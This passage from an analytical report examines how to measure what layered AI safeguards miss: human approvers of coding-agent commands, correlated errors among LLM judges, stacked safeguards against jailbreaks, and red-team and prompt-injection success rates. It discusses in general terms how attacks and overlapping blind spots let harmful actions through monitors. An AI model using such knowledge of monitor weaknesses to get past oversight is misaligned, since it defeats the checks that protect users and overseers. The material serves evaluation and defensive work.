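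A calibration set may not include rare kinds of harm. If a type of harm makes up 1% of harmful outputs, a random sample of 100 harmful outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of it. The set will also lack any type of harm that first appears after the company builds it.

If such a new type grows to 10% of the 2,000 harmful outputs and the judge misses all of it, the judge's true miss rate rises from 20% to 28%. The miss rate on the calibration set is still 20%, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a total of about 1,800, which leaves out the 200 new cases. Labelling random live outputs could reveal the new cases if the labellers recognise the harm, but even a sample of 15,400 would contain only one or two of them.

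## Measuring what human reviewers miss

On the invented slide, the human reviewer has the lowest miss rate of the three layers, at 5%. Reviewing at work is different from labelling data to test the guardrail and the judge, though a committee may find the 5% believable because people do both. Someone labelling a calibration set expects harmful cases and has time to look for them, while a reviewer at work may go through hundreds of harmless items before a harmful one appears, often with a machine's verdict beside each item.

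### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves or refuses the agent's commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people do this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and the auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

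The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and missed 86.4%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and missed 11%. With so many testers, the uncertainty from chance alone is small, with a range of 84% to 88% for the human miss rate.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random.

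Anthropic makes the classifier, and it published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they had no code of their own to lose. Some may have approved the command because they reasonably assumed nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers working on a live system might refuse more often. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtle ones more often. The study also covers only one kind of task, which is quite different from reading a chatbot's answers.

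Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

### What the testers added to the classifier

Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, the study also provides a rare measurement of how a human control's misses overlap with an automated control's. Anthropic published the totals and the two counts where the testers and the classifier disagreed (800 and 6). The other counts in the table and the percentages below it are calculated from these.

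| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 13.6% of all commands. The 95% interval for 6 out of 116 is about 2% to 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same one, the interval should be wider.

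Both missed the same 110 commands, a joint miss rate of 10.4%. If their misses were independent, the joint rate would be 9.5%, the product of their separate miss rates. The correlation ρ between their misses is about 0.09. This is low, but the highest value possible with such unequal miss rates is 0.14.

Assuming independence therefore misestimates the joint miss rate by less than one percentage point, but it is much less accurate at predicting what the human layer adds. If the misses were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the commands that the classifier missed, but they refused only six. Adding the testers to the classifier raises the risk-reduction factor from 9.1 to 9.6.

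If the analyst replaced the reviewer's 5% on the slide with the testers' conditional miss rate of 94.8%, the total would rise from 2 harmful outputs a month to 38, and the factor would fall from 1,000 to 53. The testers' rate is a poor substitute because the company's reviewers do a different job, but the analyst has no evidence for the 5%.

The testers and the classifier also reviewed the commands independently rather than one after the other. A person reviewing after the classifier would see only the commands it had allowed. With fewer prompts to answer, that person might be more attentive, or might trust the classifier's approval and be less attentive. Auto mode doesn't normally include this second check. It returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

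### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

Few companies have run a test like this, but many log how often their reviewers approve requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate alone doesn't measure how much reviewers miss.

When dangerous prompts are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how users respond to harmless ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous prompt and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of prompts and misses nothing dangerous. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, also approves 97% but misses 97% of the dangerous ones.

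Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast suggests that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger either.

Usage records are more helpful for estimating the reviewer's coverage. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users refused 13.6% of those they saw, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. The true share may be lower, because almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to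 allow practically anything.

### When harmful cases are rare

People miss a larger share of the targets in a visual search when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared in the images observers searched. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary of the experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

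Training doesn't remove the low prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that these professionals also miss rare targets. Motivation seems to help, judging by the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is another reason to expect developers guarding their own code to do better than Anthropic's testers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to lapses of attention.

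How often a kind of target appears also affects how likely people are to miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches common kinds of harm may therefore still miss most cases of a rare kind.

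*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change measurably. They missed more targets and made fewer false alarms, as a guardrail does when an engineer raises its threshold. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in the evidence people needed, so the published average may be too high.

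The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Many reviewers don't get such feedback at work, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect.

When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they can begin to include borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer. Reading AI outputs probably resembles this task more than it resembles searching an X-ray. Reviewers who rarely see serious harm might therefore start to reject milder outputs instead of missing more of the serious ones. Only a test on the actual task can show which effect is stronger.

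Even if all cases were equally hard, the low-prevalence effect would make the layers' misses dependent. In the running example, the guardrail and the judge reduce the share of harmful outputs from one in 1,000 to about one in 50,000 before review. The better these two layers work, the less often the reviewer sees harmful outputs, and the higher the reviewer's miss rate may be. The laboratory evidence doesn't show how much higher, since most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases.

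### When a machine has already given a verdict

Reviewers often see an automated judge's decision before making their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

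| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but much of it remained. The percentages aren't miss rates, because a radiologist can give the wrong rating without overlooking a cancer. The review also cautions against applying them directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

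A later experiment is closer to the case of a judge that wrongly passes a harmful output. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that when an AI system wrongly gave the all-clear, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, so the miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

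General training in using AI may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

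If a company shows its reviewers the judge's verdict, testing them without it will give the wrong miss rate. Reviewers who see the verdict will tend to repeat the judge's errors, even on cases they would have found easy alone. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided should prevent this, although the reviewer may work more slowly.

### Reviewers who do better

People sometimes catch most of what they are supposed to catch. At many airports, software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these threats. It cites earlier studies with detection rates of about 80% and 90%.

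These screeners are trained and certified for a single task, and they regularly get feedback on their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Anthropic's testers had none of these advantages, so the gap between miss rates of 12% and 86% is not surprising.

However, the 12% may be too favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. The screening figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but they show how much the result can depend on how a test presents the threat.

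For AI systems, the most useful comparison would be with experts who have enough time and context to judge an agent's actions, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure their miss rate. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if users examine those changes more closely than a routine prompt, but Anthropic did not test that kind of review in its study.

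### Running a seeded test

A company can measure what its reviewers miss with seeded tests, which add known harmful cases to their normal work without warning. Threat image projection is a permanent test of this kind, and Anthropic's study used one seeded case per person.

The cases should resemble the harmful outputs that reach the reviewer. If reviewers in the running example see only what the judge flags, the company should seed harmful outputs that the guardrail missed and the judge flagged, perhaps taken from past incidents with the details changed. Obvious examples written by the testing team would lead the company to overestimate how often reviewers catch harmful outputs.

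Seeded harmful outputs should arrive in the same queue and format as real outputs, with the same information beside them. If a reviewer approves one, the software must keep it from reaching a customer. The company should record the reason for each rejection, because a reviewer who rejects a seeded output for bad spelling hasn't caught the harm. It also needs to check how often reviewers reject harmless outputs, or a team that rejects nearly everything will appear excellent.

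Even at airports, seeded cases can look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how the images were selected, the researchers found that 34% had a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, their miss rate on the realistic ones would be about 18%, compared with 12% across all images. A company could run the same check by asking people who weren't tested to pick out the seeded cases from a mixed set.

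Seeding also makes harmful outputs more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert. If the judge flags 1% of harmless outputs, the reviewers' queue has about 20,000 outputs a month, of which 160 are harmful. The company needs about 60 seeded cases to support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%. Adding them all in one month would increase the number of harmful cases by 38%, while spreading them over four months would increase it by 9% each month.

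This test would not work if the reviewers instead read a random 10% of what the judge passes. They would normally see four harmful outputs a month among almost 200,000, so even one seeded case a month would increase the harmful outputs they see by a quarter. At one case a month, the test would take five years. A faster test would measure how reviewers perform when they see harm more often than usual.

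*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeding can change the performance it is meant to measure. In one experiment, people searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Adding 50 seeded targets to 150 ordinary trials raised the detection rate for the ordinary targets from 68% to 76%. In another experiment, where all the seeded targets were the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that the seeded targets drew people's attention towards similar shapes.

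This improvement is welcome if the company keeps the seeded cases in the queue permanently. If it runs the test only once, the reviewers may miss more afterward than they did during the test. A company that seeds only dangerous medical advice may make its reviewers better at spotting such advice, but it won't learn how often they miss fraud. The seeded cases should therefore cover every kind of harm for which the company wants to claim a miss rate, with enough cases of each kind to support the claim.

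*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding with test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. However, double review doubles the work and doesn't by itself measure what both reviewers miss.

Suppose the company spreads 60 seeded cases over four months and its reviewers miss six. Their measured miss rate on flagged harmful outputs is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. If the slide's other two rates are right, this interval means the reviewers release between 6 and 33 of the 160 harmful outputs that the judge flags each month. Adding the 40 that the judge misses brings the total to between 46 and 73, which gives a risk-reduction factor between 27 and 43. Even perfect reviewers could not raise the factor above 50, because those 40 would still get through.

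## Experiments on several layers together

Anthropic's study measured how much a human control's misses overlap with those of one automated control. Two 2026 preprints measured the overlap among automated controls. One found a pair of layers whose combined miss rate could be estimated with little error by multiplying their individual miss rates. The other found no such pair, but the two preprints tested very different layers.

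### A rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five controls, or layers, that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run. The test set has 1,119 labelled actions: 560 that a control should block, 379 harmless ones and 180 that deserve only a warning. One control is a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands. The other four are language models used as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Every layer judged every action, so Yang could count the harmful actions that any combination of layers missed.

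| Layers | Separate miss rates | Product | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| All five layers | 1.4% to 17% | 0.0004% | 0.4% (2 of 560) |

Opus missed 7 of the 75 harmful actions that the rule layer missed, a conditional miss rate of 9%, which is close to its 10.5% miss rate on all harmful actions. But it missed 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed, or 49%. A company that already used Haiku and added Opus would halve the number of harmful actions that get through, whereas multiplying the two models' miss rates predicts a tenfold reduction.

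Multiplying the miss rates of all five layers predicts one joint miss in about 280,000 harmful actions. Yang found two in 560, about 1,000 times the predicted rate. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is over 100 times the predicted rate.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would give the measured joint miss rate:

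equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.54%, so their typical rate is also 10.54%. Their joint miss rate is 5.18%, so the two judges together are equivalent to ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32 independent layers. The rule layer and Opus together are equivalent to 2.06.

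The same formula applies to the running example, where the slide's three miss rates have a geometric mean of 10%. In the earlier version with very hard cases, the joint miss rate was 2.8%, so the three layers were equivalent to only 1.56 independent layers with a 10% miss rate each.

Two layers get their lowest possible score when they overlap completely. This minimum is 1 if their miss rates are equal. Otherwise it is higher, because the joint miss rate equals the better layer's rate, which is lower than the typical rate. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each result. A score of 1.75 means that the layers are close to independent if the minimum is 1.05, but that they overlap almost completely if it is 1.73.

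The score also doesn't measure how well each layer works. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three sets of cases, but Yang had used one of those sets to tune the rules and had added rules after seeing failures on the other. On the third set, which covers cloud accounts, databases and similar systems that the rules weren't written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if such a layer fails independently of a judge, it lets through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

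### What an extra layer catches

To see which layer is worth adding, Yang took each possible group of three judges, found the harmful actions that all three missed, and counted how many of them a further layer would block. The rule layer blocked between 17 and 28, depending on the group, and the remaining judge blocked between 0 and 13.

A better score for a single layer didn't always help the stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. On the analyst's slide, this would raise the risk-reduction factor by a quarter, but in the test, the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

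Using judges from different companies also made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets. Pairs of this judge and one of the others were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

### Counting cases sent to a human

The layers could also return "review", which sends an action to a human. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions and let 8 others through. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch, as in the table above, and 9.8% if only a block counts.

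Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions, although some changed only in degree. For example, GPT-5.5 seems to catch 21 harmful actions that all three Claude judges missed, but it blocked only 13 and sent the other eight to a human. The choice also changes the product for all five layers from one in 280,000 to one in 26,000, while the number of joint misses stays at two.

Yang's test had no human reviewer, so it can't show which count is right. A company that knows its reviewers' miss rate on escalated cases can avoid the choice:

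miss rate = (cases let through + cases escalated × reviewers' miss rate) / all harmful cases

GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 1.8% with the slide's 5% miss rate for the reviewer, and 8.7% if reviewers missed 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. A company that counts every escalation as a catch and then multiplies by the reviewer's miss rate counts the reviewer's effect twice.

### Which model gave the verdict

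Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a log field that records the model used. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules, so comparing Opus's accuracy on the two sets also means comparing two versions of the model. Yang found no correlation with the rule layer's misses for either version.

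Error rates can also differ widely between model versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms on the 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. Yang had collected those verdicts with different instructions and larger batches, so a miss rate may also depend on how the company's software calls the model.

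### Why the rule layer's independence is unproven

The correlations between the rule layer's misses and each judge's were close to zero, but this doesn't establish independence. The rule layer and Opus had 7 joint misses out of 560, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.6% for their joint miss rate. The true rate could therefore be almost twice the product of their individual miss rates.

Yang formally tested the layers for independence using the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses a case when the other misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. Independent layers have a ratio of 1, and Yang had decided in advance to accept ratios between 0.5 and 2 as close enough. None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no correlation.

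The result was weaker on cases from another team. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets, and each layer failed to block most of them. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their failures were slightly less than halfway from complete overlap to independence. The failures of paired judges were even closer to complete overlap.

Yang built the rule layer, and the same project produced all three main sets of cases. For the cloud set, the project discarded 31 of 224 cases because a human annotator disagreed with the original label. The remaining cases were probably clearer than those a company would meet in use. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the controls. An attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it.

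### Errors that language models share

The overlap between Yang's judges is consistent with larger studies of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

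The 60% figure can't be converted into a joint miss rate, because two judges that both miss a harmful output have necessarily given the same wrong answer, "harmless". A stack's reliability depends on how often its judges are wrong on the same case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong on the same items. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

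Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

A panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. This measure is for panels that decide by majority, so Yang's measure fits a stack of controls better. Yang's formula gives about 2.6 equivalent layers when applied to Kohli's published error rates.

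More recent models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and it was 0.60 on a dataset about safety.

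Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. The small models were right only about 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their errors were on cases the stronger models got right. Combining both groups raised the accuracy of a majority vote on the safety dataset from 67% to 71%. Hossain's and Kohli's tests both count every kind of error, whereas a joint miss rate counts only harmful cases that the judges pass.

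### Seven safeguards around one model

The other stack study is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the source of the correlation formula used earlier. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a language model and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. The safeguards include a guard model that classifies both prompts and answers, filters that check the prompt's wording, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusals.

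They made all three of the measurements described earlier: attacking each safeguard separately, giving the safeguards identical prompts, and attacking the whole stack. Some requests get past almost any safeguard because the model readily answers them, so separate attacks can succeed on the same requests even if the safeguards share no weaknesses. To measure this baseline, they ran the same attack three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. The correlations between safeguards, leaving out the guard model, were 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.03, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates, so these correlations don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, mainly because it stopped nearly everything.

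This means that the experiment can't attribute the overlap to the safeguards, but not that the safeguards fail independently, since independence would give a correlation of zero. Differences in how readily the unprotected model answered each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation among the safeguards other than the guard model.

When the same 800 prompts were run through each safeguard, two safeguards blocked none and left every answer unchanged. Their misses therefore had a correlation of 1, both with each other and with the misses when no safeguard was used. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. A high correlation can therefore mean that two layers do nothing, and a tester can detect this by running the same prompts without them.

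### What the assembled stack let through

The guard model accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards together without it. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. With one of the six in place, the rate was between 65% and 75%.

| Estimate for the six safeguards | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
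| Requests that got past all six when tested separately | 47% |
| Assembled stack | 57% |

The 14% is this report's calculation from the published rates. It is so low because each rate includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. Five of the six safeguards made no detectable difference on their own, but multiplying the rates treats each of those five as if it stopped about a quarter of attacks.

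Alotaibi and Ahmed's composed estimate of 47% avoids this mistake by counting the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. It is still ten percentage points too low. They attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably explains part of it, because an attack that fails in one run may succeed in the next. By the correlation formula, two runs with no safeguard, each succeeding on 74% of requests, would both succeed on only about 67%, so the composed estimate would be about seven points too low even with no safeguards in place.

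Interactions are easier to see in the results for harmless prompts. With no safeguards, the model refused 8 of 100 such prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts, but the full stack refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, and together they made it refuse the other 23 prompts, which it had answered with each safeguard alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

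These rates are weak evidence about current products. The main experiment used Vicuna-7B and was repeated on Llama-2-7b, both small models from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because it is weakly protected and so produces enough failures to measure how they overlap. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the six-safeguard stack let through 6.3% of attacks, while the composed estimate was 1.3%. The correlations between safeguards were too unstable to interpret.

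The results also depend on the attack. On Vicuna, the guard model let through 3% of attempts with one method and 19% with another, even though the second method used about a thirtieth as many tries.

### Why the two studies differ

Yang's rule layer uses no model, whereas most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards act on the same language model or read its internal activity. Their closest equivalent to the rule layer, a filter that looks for unusual text, blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so their experiment couldn't show whether a working rule layer fails independently of the other safeguards.

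The tests also measure different things. Yang's layers each checked the same fixed set of actions without changing what the others received, so the interactions that Alotaibi and Ahmed saw couldn't occur. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker adapted to each safeguard. Yang's near-match with the product is therefore more relevant to an agent's accidental mistakes than to attacks.

Both studies found that part of the overlap arises because some cases are harder than others, but neither could identify the cause of the rest. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. Both studies recommend measuring the assembled stack. Both are preprints, as are the papers by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues. Kim and colleagues published their paper at a peer-reviewed conference.

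In the running example, if the guardrail is a list of rules and the harmful outputs are of kinds it was written for, Yang's results give some support for multiplying its 10% miss rate by the judge's 20%, which leaves 40 harmful outputs a month. If the guardrail is a language model, its misses may overlap with the judge's about as much as those of Yang's judges overlapped with each other. The median correlation for pairs of those judges was 0.43 when only a block counted as a catch. At that value, about 143 harmful outputs a month would get past both layers. Neither study included human reviewers, so neither supports multiplying the result by the reviewer's 5%.

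## What red teaming can and cannot estimate

A company can also test its whole stack through red teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to make a system do something its controls should prevent. Some testers work by hand, and others run programs that generate thousands of attempts. If they attack the whole stack, the results already reflect any tendency of the layers to miss the same attacks.

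A single successful attack proves that a failure exists. Red teaming can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in a labelled test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of red-team statistics.

Testers can also check whether earlier fixes still work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions when OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But rerunning only those attacks would have missed the additional jailbreaks that OpenAI found when it searched for new kinds of attack. These got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI had to add further mitigations.

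### Why an attack success rate is not a miss rate

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which sounds like the joint miss rate on the analyst's slide. Suppose the company hires testers who choose 50 harmful goals and try each one 20 times. Of the 1,000 attempts, 25 succeed, achieving 15 different goals. The attack success rate is 2.5% if the testers count attempts and 30% if they count goals. Used as a joint miss rate, 2.5% would give a risk-reduction factor of 40, and 30% would give a factor of about 3.

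Neither belongs on the slide. The testers chose the goals and wrote every attempt to get past the controls, while many of the 2,000 harmful outputs a month may come from users who weren't trying to cause harm. So the success rate in a test is probably higher than the miss rate in use, but it could be lower if real attackers are more persistent or the testers overlooked a common kind of accident.

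Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates often can't be compared. For a valid comparison, the rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately. Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each harmful request and using a scoring program to pick the one most likely to count as a success, while the 31% came from generating one answer per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

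The number of attempts can matter more than the method. Chouldechova and colleagues gave one model 160 unmodified requests, sampled 50 answers to each, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate.

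The choice of cases has a similar effect. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers the harmless requests will appear unsafe.

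Scoring errors can also make one of two equally safe systems look safer. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each system, and an automated judge scores 80% of the answers from each correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rates could still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of real successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, but recognises 76% of real successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes. The company would need to measure the judge's errors separately for each system, as it would when correcting a count of harmful outputs.

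The testers' earlier work also affects the rate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its predecessors, and OpenAI warns that the older models' results on these prompts don't represent real traffic. The test also leaves out OpenAI's production classifiers, so it measures only one layer of protection.

On another set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because the number of attempts is the same. But the 8.5% alone doesn't give the success rate of a single attempt. That rate would be about 0.6% if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but 8.5% if attempts always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others. OpenAI's chart therefore also shows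 results for one and ten attempts.

### No successes in 720 attempts

When no attack succeeds, the number of independent trials determines what the tester can claim. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in material a coding agent reads could make the agent take harmful, irreversible actions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without letting Anthropic see them beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

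If 72 scenarios are each attempted ten times without a success, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.4% at 95% confidence, provided the 720 trials are independent. Repeated attempts at one scenario are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit rises to about 4%, the figure for 72 trials.

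The 4% limit is valid however similar the repeats are, as long as the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. The right limit may be closer to 0.4%, but a test with no successes gives no data on how much the repeats vary. An analyst who has only the published result should therefore use 4%.

Repeats help find attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But to lower the limit, Trajectory Labs would have done better to try 720 different scenarios once each.

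Even a 0.4% success rate per attempt may not be reassuring if attackers can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

The 72 scenarios aren't a random sample of current attacks either. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested. The result shows how well attacks developed on that model work against newer ones. An attacker who optimises against the current model could do better. Anthropic also paid for the test and published it to support its own product. Anthropic couldn't prepare for the scenarios because they were kept secret, but it had no obligation to publish an unfavourable result.

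The test provides even less evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% with no additional safeguards, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. If the attempts were independent, the test would have had about a 14% chance of recording no successes even if auto mode had no effect.

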